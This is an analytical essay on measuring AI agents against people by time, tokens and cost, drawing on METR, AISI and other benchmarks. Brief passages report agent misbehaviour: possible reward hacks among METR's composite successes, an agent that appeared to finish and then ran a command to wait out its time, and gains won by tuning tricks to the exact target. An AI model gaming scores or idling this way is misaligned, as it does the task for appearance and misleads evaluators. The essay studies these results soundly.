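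Speed-ups multiply, so a model that reaches a 52-fold speed-up is not 13 times as good as a person who reaches 4-fold in a working day. A 4-fold speed-up is two doublings, and a 52-fold one is 5.7. If each doubling took a person as long as the first two did on average, they would need between 11 and 23 hours to reach 52-fold. Later doublings are usually harder, so the true time is probably longer, and some people might never reach 52-fold.

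Anthropic calls this kind of work superhuman. That is plausible for a budget of one working day, because the gap would remain even if the human estimate were off by a factor of two. But the figures don't show what a person could achieve in a week, or whether the fastest human solution would beat the model's, as it did on the hiring test. The size of the speedup also depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

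The same essay describes a comparison that did last about a week, on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, sharing their findings as they went, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours.

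If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours. At the same pace, the researchers would have reached 97% after about 340 hours, less than half of what the agents used. Assuming a constant pace favors the researchers, because the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. To compare the two at 80 hours of work, we would need Anthropic to report how far the agents had got after 80 combined hours. Someone who cares only about the deadline can reasonably ignore the difference in total hours, because many agents can work at once.

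The result comes from the company itself, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models at full production scale. Still, it fits the pattern from RE-Bench and *PaperBench* less well than the optimization results do, because it concerns research over several days, where people used to have the advantage. In the 2026 AtCoder contest, described earlier, agents also beat people over a longer period than earlier agents could.

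### When engineers work with agents

How much people can do in a given time also changes, because engineers now use AI agents themselves. METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, tested how much a better model helps them. It randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a task much like the one in RE-Bench. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

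METR describes the study as a pilot of the method and published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main publications. The study covers a single task, of a kind that agents do especially well. The eight hours include only people's active time, so the time an agent spends working during its user's lunch break isn't counted.

Nobody in either group worked without AI, which avoids a problem that had spoiled an earlier METR experiment. That experiment, begun in August 2025, was a larger follow-up to a study with data from early 2025, which found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 20% longer. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the follow-up's results unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who expected to gain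 most from AI were likely the ones who declined, so the experiment probably understates how much AI speeds people up. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

For the same reason, it is getting harder to measure how well an unaided expert does with eight hours. The experts willing to work for a day without AI may no longer be typical.

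Suppose an engineer reads the code while an agent works for the first 2.5 hours, then takes over and improves the agent's solution at their usual rate. Based on the earlier curves, they would score 0.80 after eight hours, compared with 0.59 for the agent alone and 0.65 for the engineer alone. They would never be behind the agent, even at the short budgets where it beats an engineer working alone.

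That assumes the engineer can understand the agent's solution quickly enough to build on it. Hume worried that in his two-hour test, people trying to direct Claude would always be a step behind, and that their best strategy might be to just watch.

If the engineer has a better agent, with a ceiling of 0.9, the best moment to take over moves from about 2.5 hours to about 4.4 hours. At eight hours, the engineer and the agent together score 0.95 and the agent alone scores 0.89, so the engineer adds only 0.06, compared with 0.21 with the older agent.

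The engineer and the better agent score 0.80 after four hours, the same score as the pair with the older agent after eight. By METR's measure, this is a twofold speed-up, close to the 1.8 in the pilot. But in this example the engineer hasn't changed any code by then, so the whole speed-up comes from the agent. To measure how much people contribute, an evaluator would also have to compare each group with the same model working alone for the same length of time.

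## How does an AI agent's horizon change with its token and computing budget?

An AI agent's horizon grows with its token budget, then levels off. On METR's software tasks, an agent from late 2025 gained little beyond about 5 million tokens per attempt, while on hacking tasks agents of the same period were still improving at 50 million. A person who keeps making progress has a horizon proportional to the time they have, but agents often stop working or begin repeating themselves long before they run out of tokens. In those cases, a larger budget can't help.

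### Why evaluators count tokens

Clock time is a poor way to set an agent's budget. An operator can run many copies at once, and the same task can take an agent twenty minutes one day and an hour another day just because the model's provider is busier. METR doesn't report how long agents take, because the time varies so much with the provider and the agent's setup.

Clock time is just as unhelpful for comparing models. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on finding and fixing bugs in web applications. Grok 4.6 averaged 12 minutes per task and Qwen 3.8 Flash averaged 102, but their success rates were similar, at 59% and 57.5%.

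Tokens measure how much text a model processes, however fast the computers are. The totals look enormous because an agent usually rereads the whole conversation before every action. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and so on. After $n$ steps it has processed

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At that rate, an agent uses up 10 million tokens in about 140 steps, although the conversation is then only 140,000 tokens long. Many programs replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary, which slows this growth.

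### How METR checks its limit

METR gives different models different token limits. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) lists 8 million tokens per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million, the most it had used until then. That limit didn't allow twice as much work as GPT-5's, because OpenAI's interface made METR's program use more tokens for each action.

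After the runs, METR calculates what the horizon would have been at every smaller token limit, counting any run that hadn't finished within that limit as a failure. If the horizon stops rising well before the actual limit, more tokens would probably not have helped. A jump just before the limit may mean the agents were rushing to submit. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens.

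This check can't show what would happen above the limit. When Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, its performance had not clearly leveled off at 8 million tokens. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary estimate of the horizon barely changed.

These agents had horizons of only a few hours. Much longer tasks may need much larger budgets, since a limit that is generous for a four-hour task could easily be too low for a four-week one. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, agents rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Each attempt can use 10 billion tokens, about 300 times METR's largest limit above, and run for seven days. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer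 without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, but even an agent that remembered some of it would have to write thousands of lines.

### How much more tokens help

To compare measurements at different budgets, suppose that the horizon $h$ grows as a power of the token budget $B$:

$$h = c \times B^{a}$$

If $a = 0$, extra tokens don't lengthen the horizon. If $a = 1$, doubling the budget doubles the horizon, as it does for a person who keeps making progress. METR's two measurements of Claude Opus 4.5 imply that $a$ was close to 0 between 8 and 32 million tokens.

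A study of hacking tasks by Lyptus Research suggests a much higher value. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. These figures give

$$a = \frac{\ln(10.5/3.1)}{\ln 5} \approx 0.76$$

so each doubling of the budget would lengthen the horizon about 1.7-fold.

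That is probably too high. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the findings, says the larger figure came from rerunning the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If so, the agent got a second attempt at those tasks as well as more tokens. With a slope of 0.84, a second, independent attempt at 2 million tokens would by itself raise the horizon to about 8.9 hours. Real attempts aren't independent, so the second attempt would have helped less than that, but it could still explain a good part of the gain.

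Better evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and about 8% of the tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens. If this pattern continued, going from 50 to 250 million tokens would add only about as many points as going from 10 to 50 million.

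AISI has also tested agents on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau in the models it tested then.

AISI deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens when it measures horizons on its shorter hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the limit, the best models succeed so often that nobody could calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, and without it, the model always solved the sixth too.

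Results outside security are more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five other benchmarks, with budgets well above their usual levels. Some budgets rose far more than others, so the last column shows the average gain per doubling.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | New budget | Average gain, points | Gain per doubling |
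|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

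McFadyen and colleagues conclude that agents have little room to improve on the two software benchmarks beyond the usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but is less clear for TerminalBench. They raised TerminalBench's budget by only 37%, and all six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. Its gain per doubling of the budget is also close to FrontierMath's, though the FrontierMath result is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

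### One long run

An operator with more tokens to spend can let one agent work longer, run it several times and keep the best result, or have several agents work together. A longer run suits tasks where each step builds on the one before, such as debugging. How much the extra time helps depends on how soon the agent runs out of useful things to do.

*Infrathon* (2026) measured how much of their budget agents needed to reach 90% of their final performance when optimizing software that AI models run on. Budgets were in GPU-hours (hours of computing on a graphics processor). Agents typically needed 41% of the budget for whole systems, 25% for operators (the basic calculations in such software) and 12% for modules. So on operators and modules, which are smaller jobs, they typically spent at least three-quarters of the budget on the last 10% of performance.

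### Repeated attempts

By the formula given earlier, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, and the operator benefits only if they can reliably recognize a success.

Attempts by the same agent are far from independent. As described earlier, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Its overall success rate is 50%, but repeated attempts help only with the mixed tasks, so the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

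$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\left(1 - 0.5^k\right)$$

| Attempts | If all tasks were coin flips | GPT-5 near its horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 63% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 67% |

Six attempts with perfect selection gain 16 points instead of 48, and nearly all of that comes from the first three.

More attempts might raise the 67% limit, because METR makes only six per task. An agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all six 53% of the time. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time may have been like this, and it would eventually solve them with dozens of attempts.

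Using different models makes the attempts more independent, since the models fail on different tasks. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR imagined a composite agent that matched the best agent it had tested on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR warns that this is far too optimistic, because the composite uses whichever agent was luckiest on each task, chosen after the results are in, and some of those successes may have been reward hacks.

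Choosing the right result can be as hard as producing it. Someone who picks one of GPT-5's six solutions at random still has a 50% chance of success. Now suppose there is an automatic checker that accepts every correct solution and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until the checker accepts something. If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of being correct, the chance that the accepted solution is correct is

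$$\frac{p}{p + (1 - p)f}$$

Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and one wrong solution in ten. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of being correct, 91% of the accepted solutions are correct when $p$ is 50%, but only 34% are when $p$ is 5%. So on hard tasks, an agent that keeps trying until such a checker accepts a solution will usually end up with a wrong one.

Repeated attempts within a fixed budget also leave fewer tokens for each attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that had the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. With ten runs, the success rate rose from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench, and from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, where an attempt can be short.

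These gains assume that the best run is always selected, and on SWE-Bench Pro they appeared only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or 2 to 3 million per run. Part of the gain comes from using tokens that a single run often leaves unused because it stops early. Splitting the budget helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

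### Several agents working together

METR has compared programs that organize a model's work in different ways. The simplest, ReAct, lets the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. Claude Code can also start extra agents to search the code or plan the next steps. When METR repeatedly resampled its data for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct 50.7% of the time, so neither program was clearly better.

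Triframe, another of METR's programs, uses several copies of the model for every action. Some propose actions, others rate the proposals, and one gives strategic advice. With GPT-5, Triframe beat Codex, OpenAI's simpler program, in about 85% of the resamples, which isn't a statistically significant difference either. The programs also differ in their instructions and tools, so the comparisons are only indirect evidence about whether using several copies helps.

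METR's tasks are unlikely to show a large gain from agents working together, because METR avoids tasks that are easy to split into independent pieces. Anthropic's group of Claude agents, which shared their findings over 800 hours of research, did far better than two people did in a week. But that comparison doesn't show whether the agents gained from working together or from having so many hours.

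### Do agents use the time they get?

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents work for as long as they are asked to. It gave three agents 222 tasks and asked for three different working times on each, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. The agents could stop early.

| Agent | Finished within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
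|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9-fold |

Claude Fable 5.1 mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. On open-ended work such as optimization, where there is always something left to improve, how long it worked depended much more on how long it was asked to work.

GPT-6 Astra tracked time well but didn't always keep working. In 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, it appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait. In another 74 runs, it spent the last part of the time rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful.

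The longest request produced the same score as the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks and a higher score on about a quarter. The score must have fallen on the remaining one in eight or so. Each agent did each task only once at each length, so many of these changes are probably luck. The difference between the rises and the falls suggests a real improvement on about one task in ten.

The agents also had trouble predicting how long they would take. Each gave a median forecast of 15 minutes, but the median task took 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their individual forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their work will take. The agents estimated the length of a finished run more accurately when its record included clock times. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were then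 typically within about 7%, but they were off by a factor of more than five without any time cues. An agent that can't tell how long its work takes will find it hard to decide how much of a long budget to use for exploring before it commits to an approach.

Yao and colleagues tested three agents on 40 of their bug-finding tasks with time limits of 20, 40, 60 and 80 minutes, and told the agents to keep working until the deadline. Success rates rose between 20 and 40 minutes but not after that, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 40 tasks, the standard error of each success rate is about 8 points, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of 10 points, but a large gain from the extra time is unlikely.

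The agents in a study led by Princeton researchers had much more to spend. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, one question each. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars in credits for calling the model, and were encouraged to spend the credits. Both stopped with hours left and less than half of the credits spent, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

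The agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The team acknowledges that it is known for a particular position in the debate about AI progress, and it recruited some collaborators who disagreed.

### What makes a larger budget useful

How failed runs end is a good guide to whether more tokens would help. McFadyen and colleagues' program stopped a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, 99% of the unsolved runs ended this way, even when the program gave the model feedback that each answer was wrong, and a larger budget barely raised the success rate. On TerminalBench, 39% of the unsolved runs ran out of tokens, and all the models were still improving.

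An agent also gains more from repeated attempts when it is told whether its answers are correct, so it knows whether to continue. McFadyen and colleagues ran every benchmark with and without this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points.

Many hacking tasks come with this kind of feedback. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to find a string hidden in a computer system, so it knows when it hasn't succeeded and can try another way in. This probably explains much of the difference between AISI's results and those on bug-finding. Some security work lacks such feedback. *Beyond Success Rate* found that a larger budget helped Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but did little for DeepSeek V4 Flash on a test of investigating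 security incidents. On that test, agents that made the most tool calls tended to score lower.

In Yao and colleagues' tasks, an agent got no signal that it had missed the bug. In one application, a shared project board never appeared in the recipient's sidebar. Claude Opus 5 noticed the empty sidebar but decided it was intentional, because the program's existing tests didn't expect the board to be there. Another hour probably wouldn't have changed that decision. When Yao and colleagues described the bug in the request, each of the five agents they tested fixed about 96% of the bugs, compared with 35% to 51.5% without the description.

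Feedback doesn't help if the agent can't act on it. The Princeton-led team's agents reviewed their own papers and found many of the problems that the experts later raised, but mostly responded by adding caveats instead of doing the research differently.

Newer models generally make better use of large budgets. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that performance levels off at some number of tokens for the models of every period, but that this number has grown over time. Extra tokens can make up for a weaker model, but MIRI estimates that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much to run it at the same level of performance.

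McFadyen and colleagues found the same trend on FrontierMath, where Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early and later models generally kept improving. But on AISI's 32-step network attack, the oldest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, both levelled off before 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

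## Can human and AI effort be compared in money?

Human and AI effort can be compared in money, but the result depends heavily on what the person's time costs. In 2026 METR tested six agents on a program that specialists had already made very fast, and the best agent was cheaper than a person for budgets up to about $3,300. On a newer set of research problems, the strongest agent was cheaper than experts at every budget compared.

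Human and AI effort can't be compared in tokens, because people don't use them, and equal hours can cost very different amounts. METR prices an hour of a junior AI researcher's time at $150. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) prices an hour on one H100, a powerful Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), at $2.50. Over eight hours at those prices, an engineer with one H100 costs $1,220. An agent costs $20 plus its tokens with one H100, and $640 plus its tokens with 32.

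### The expenditure horizon

*Expenditure horizon* (METR, July 2026) proposed a way to compare these costs. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person with a smaller budget, and less with a larger one. The budget should cover wages, tokens and the computing power for experiments.

Write $s_A(x)$ for the improvement an agent achieves by spending $x$, and $s_H(x)$ for a person's. In a companion note on metrics, METR (2026) defines the horizon as

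$$x^* = \sup\{x \ge 0 : s_A(x) \ge s_H(x)\}$$

This is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person. It is zero if the agent never gets ahead, and it has no finite value if the agent is ahead at every budget.

A manager should spend less on the agent than the horizon. Suppose a person charges $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and an agent gains 0.9% with its first $1,000 and 1.32% with $3,300. A person would charge $2,250 for the first 0.9%, so the agent saves $1,250. The next 0.42% costs $2,300 with the agent but only $1,050 with a person. The manager should switch to the person after $1,000, because by $3,300 the whole saving is gone.

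An agent that beats a person with $1,000 may not beat a person with $2,000, even if it gets two runs at $1,000 each. METR explains this with an "apple-picking" model, in which improvements are like apples and agents can reach only some kinds. The first run makes most of the improvements within the agent's reach, leaving little for the second.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR applied the measure to the public NanoGPT speedrun competition. Contestants train a small language model on eight H100s until its prediction error on a fixed sample of web text falls to a set level. They can change how they train the model, but not the hardware or the target. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) explained in an earlier note that such a long public record gives a rough idea of how much human effort the progress took.

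To estimate that effort, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They had spent 142 hours on a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low on the six records for which METR had the contributors' own figures. METR corrected for this by multiplying all of them by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, equivalent to a salary of $300,000 a year, the cost is

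$$16 \times \$150 = \$2{,}400$$

per 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds. Each had access to 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR later did at least 40 reruns of every solution reported as an improvement. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, at $3,300, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300.

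For Claude Opus 4.8, the speed-up at the horizon is

$$\frac{\$3{,}300}{\$2{,}500 \text{ per } 1\%} \approx 1.3\%$$

That cuts training time by about 1.1 seconds, and a person would need about 21 hours to achieve the same. METR estimates that people's work on all 82 records was worth about $250,000, so the agents' contribution was small.

### How much the result depends on the human rate

METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher human cost, roughly what 16 hours of work would cost at $75 and $600 an hour. A rate of $600 an hour is about $1.2 million a year, which a frontier engineer might plausibly cost.

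| Hourly rate | Cost of 16 hours | Cost per 1% that METR tested | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | $1,200 | $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $150 | $2,400 | $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $600 | $9,600 | $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the cost per 1% gives the speed-up the agent had reached by then. For Claude Opus 4.8, this speed-up is 0.12% in the first row, 1.32% in the second and 1.44% in the third. The agent gained little after the first $3,300, so above that point its horizon grows almost in proportion to the human rate. When the human rate is low, people overtake the agent before it has made its main gains.

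The top and bottom rows are the least certain. An agent's progress comes in steps, so at $1,200 per 1% instead of $1,000, the agent might stay ahead through one more step and have a horizon far above $120. The $14,400 figure is more than METR allowed for a run, so it assumes Claude Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more with the extra money.

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran them inefficiently. But cheaper experiments would barely change the middle row. If Claude Opus 4.8 can't get beyond a 1.44% speed-up, then even with free experiments its horizon can't exceed the $3,600 that a person would charge for the same speed-up.

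A more expensive engineer may also be faster. If an engineer paid $600 an hour needed only 8 hours per 1%, each 1% would cost $4,800, and Claude Opus 4.8's horizon would be between $6,300 and $6,900. But the 16-hour figure is already based on specialists' work. Ten of the speedrun's 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up. One of the two people METR interviewed needed about 70 hours for their first record, mostly to learn the code and the submission process, and about ten minutes for their latest. A highly paid engineer who had never seen the speedrun could easily need more than 16 hours per 1%.

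### Other weaknesses of the estimate

The 16 hours probably leave out a lot of human work. According to METR's interview notes, one contributor reported about 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over a year, though METR's main text mentions only several days. Spreading 500 hours over that person's 18 records would add about 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. Three of the six records also drew on published research, and METR didn't count the time spent on that research. Nor do the 16 hours include the time of people who tried but never set a record. These omissions all make human work look cheaper than it is and shorten the agents' horizons.

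Claude Opus 4.6's estimates are a weak independent check. For one record, a contributor reported 40 hours, mostly spent on reading and experiments, but the model estimated about 7 because the final code change was small. The correction factor of 1.58 is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which alone puts the human cost between about $1,600 and $3,900 per 1%.

The contributors were volunteers, so nobody paid $150 an hour for this work. They could choose ideas that interested them and stop when they ran out of ideas, which a company's employees often can't do. Their computing power cost only about $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor across all their records, and METR left this out of the human cost.

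The starting point also matters, since the easiest improvements were gone by record 78. In the apple-picking model, earlier human work makes further progress harder for both people and agents, so it doesn't put agents at a relative disadvantage. Earlier work by agents does, and at least one of the previous records, number 72, came from an AI system. METR had a good reason not to start much earlier, because in trial runs from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 was partly remembering the answers. It proposed "known speedrun improvements" that people had made after that record.

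Some of the agents' gains would also be of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would accept changes worth roughly 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rejected changes included tricks that worked only because the agent had tuned them to the exact target. If only acceptable changes counted, the horizons would be at most about $2,200 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $1,200 for GPT-5.5.

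### Newer models

METR's study covers models up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study leaves out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which could do considerably better.

The best evidence on newer models comes from Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, which has eight new AI research problems. On each problem, a person or a model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert on each problem. Each expert and model had at most 40 hours of computing on one H100.

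Claude Opus 5.5's final score was on average 1.14 times that of the best experts. Its run cost $282, including tokens and computing, while an expert's run cost $9,123 at a wage of $119 an hour. On the four problems for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people for less money. It therefore has no finite expenditure horizon on those problems, at least within the budgets they observed. In such cases, METR suggests comparing what a person and an agent would each spend to reach the same score.

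This result depends much less on the human wage than the speedrun result does. Wages made up most of the experts' cost because they typically worked for 67 hours, but even at a tenth of the wage, an expert's run would cost roughly $1,900, nearly seven times as much as the agent's. The comparison also includes the cost of only one expert per problem, although finding the best one meant paying at least two.

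But these problems favor agents in some ways. They give quick scores with little noise, and nobody had spent two years improving the starting solutions. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, Claude Opus 5 needed about twice as much compute to reach a given result, though with so few problems the change wasn't statistically significant. They didn't test people with the scoring rule hidden.

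Newer models have also done better on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports that Claude Fable 5 cut the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in 8.7 days. The human record was 2,600, so the agent closed 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

Nobody has estimated the human cost on this version, so these results don't give an expenditure horizon. Claude Fable 5's reduction equals about 19 successive cuts of 1%. At METR's figure of $2,500 per cut, human labor for the same reduction would cost about $47,000. But METR estimates that in the speedrun's early days, when contributors could borrow known techniques, each 1% cut cost only about $200. At that rate the labor would cost about $3,700, slightly less than the $4,200 that the agent's GPUs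 would cost at $2.50 an hour. Prime Intellect started the agents from a much less optimized program than METR did, so the lower rate may be closer to the true human cost.

### What agents cost per hour of human work

Another way to compare costs is to divide the cost of running an agent on a task by the time a person would need. If a task takes a person two hours and the agent costs $26 to run, the agent costs $13 per human hour. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated these costs from a METR chart of how agents' 50% horizons grow with spending. He put the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour.

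| Agent | Cheapest point | Near its longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 per human hour | $13 per human hour |
| o3 | $40 per human hour | $350 per human hour |

GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. The total cost was about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. GPT-5's expenditure horizon on these tasks was $240, the total cost at which its cost per human hour reached the engineer's wage.

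These costs pay for an attempt that fails half the time, so Ord's figures understate the cost of completed work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, studied a more realistic arrangement, in which an expert reviews the model's output and does the task personally if the output isn't good enough. Suppose the attempt costs $C$, the review costs $R$, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and a person would charge $H$ for the whole task. Trying the agent once and then handing any failure to the person saves money on average when

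$$C + R < pH$$

By Ord's figures, an engineer charges $90 for a 45-minute task, while a GPT-5 attempt costs about $10 and has a 50% chance of success. Trying GPT-5 first saves money on average if reviewing its attempt costs less than $35, or about 17 minutes of the engineer's time. On a two-hour task, a GPT-5 attempt costs $240, as much as the engineer, so it can't save money even if the review is free.

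Ord found that agents with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour of equivalent human work. He concluded that METR's trend partly reflects rising spending, and that practical use will fall further behind the headline horizons. He called the evidence moderate because the chart covered few models and the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that might be several times too high.

Longer tasks cost more when people do them too, so total spending would grow even if agents stayed equally competitive. Agents would become less competitive if their cost per hour of equivalent human work rose. Epoch AI, replying to Ord's wider argument about the cost of running models, agrees with much of his analysis but doubts that the burden will last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

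Results from Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark support Epoch AI's view. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on problems that took experts about 67 hours cost $282, including computing, or roughly $4 per human hour. The tasks differ from METR's, so this doesn't show how much costs have fallen, but it does show that such long work need not be expensive. Cheaper tokens help less when experiments account for most of the cost. In the NanoGPT runs, free tokens would have cut costs by only 10 to 30%.

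### When money is the wrong measure

For urgent work, speed can matter far more than price. If a fault costs a company $10,000 an hour, an engineer who charges $600 and fixes it in one hour is a much better choice than an agent that costs $20 and takes three hours. METR notes that the same kind of curve can show progress against calendar time, but the evaluator then has to set fixed limits on everything else.

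A wage also understates the value of an expert's time when the expert is hard to replace. A company with five people who understand its training code can't get five more next week by doubling the salary. When one of them spends an hour on a routine task, the company loses the other work they would have done, which may be worth many times their pay. Using an agent for the routine task can therefore be worthwhile even if it costs more than the expert's wage.

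The market price of computing power can overstate or understate its true cost. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer GPU than the H100. One of them reached 2,930 steps, 2% below the human baseline of 2,990. At $2.50 an hour, the computing would cost about $35,000, but the company used idle machines, so the extra cost was small. At a company whose machines are always busy, each experiment delays another, and the true cost may be well above the market price.

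When GPUs are the scarce resource, how much an agent achieves per GPU-hour matters more than its total cost. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 1/32 as much as an expert, but by Jaffe and Sherburn's measure it was only 2.3 times as efficient with computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). They gave each researcher one GPU and allowed one experiment at a time, so the figure describes how quickly a researcher makes progress on a single machine. Adding a second machine isn't equivalent to doubling efficiency, because a researcher can't use the results of one experiment to plan another that runs at the same time.

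## How should a horizon be stated, and what does that change in forecasts?

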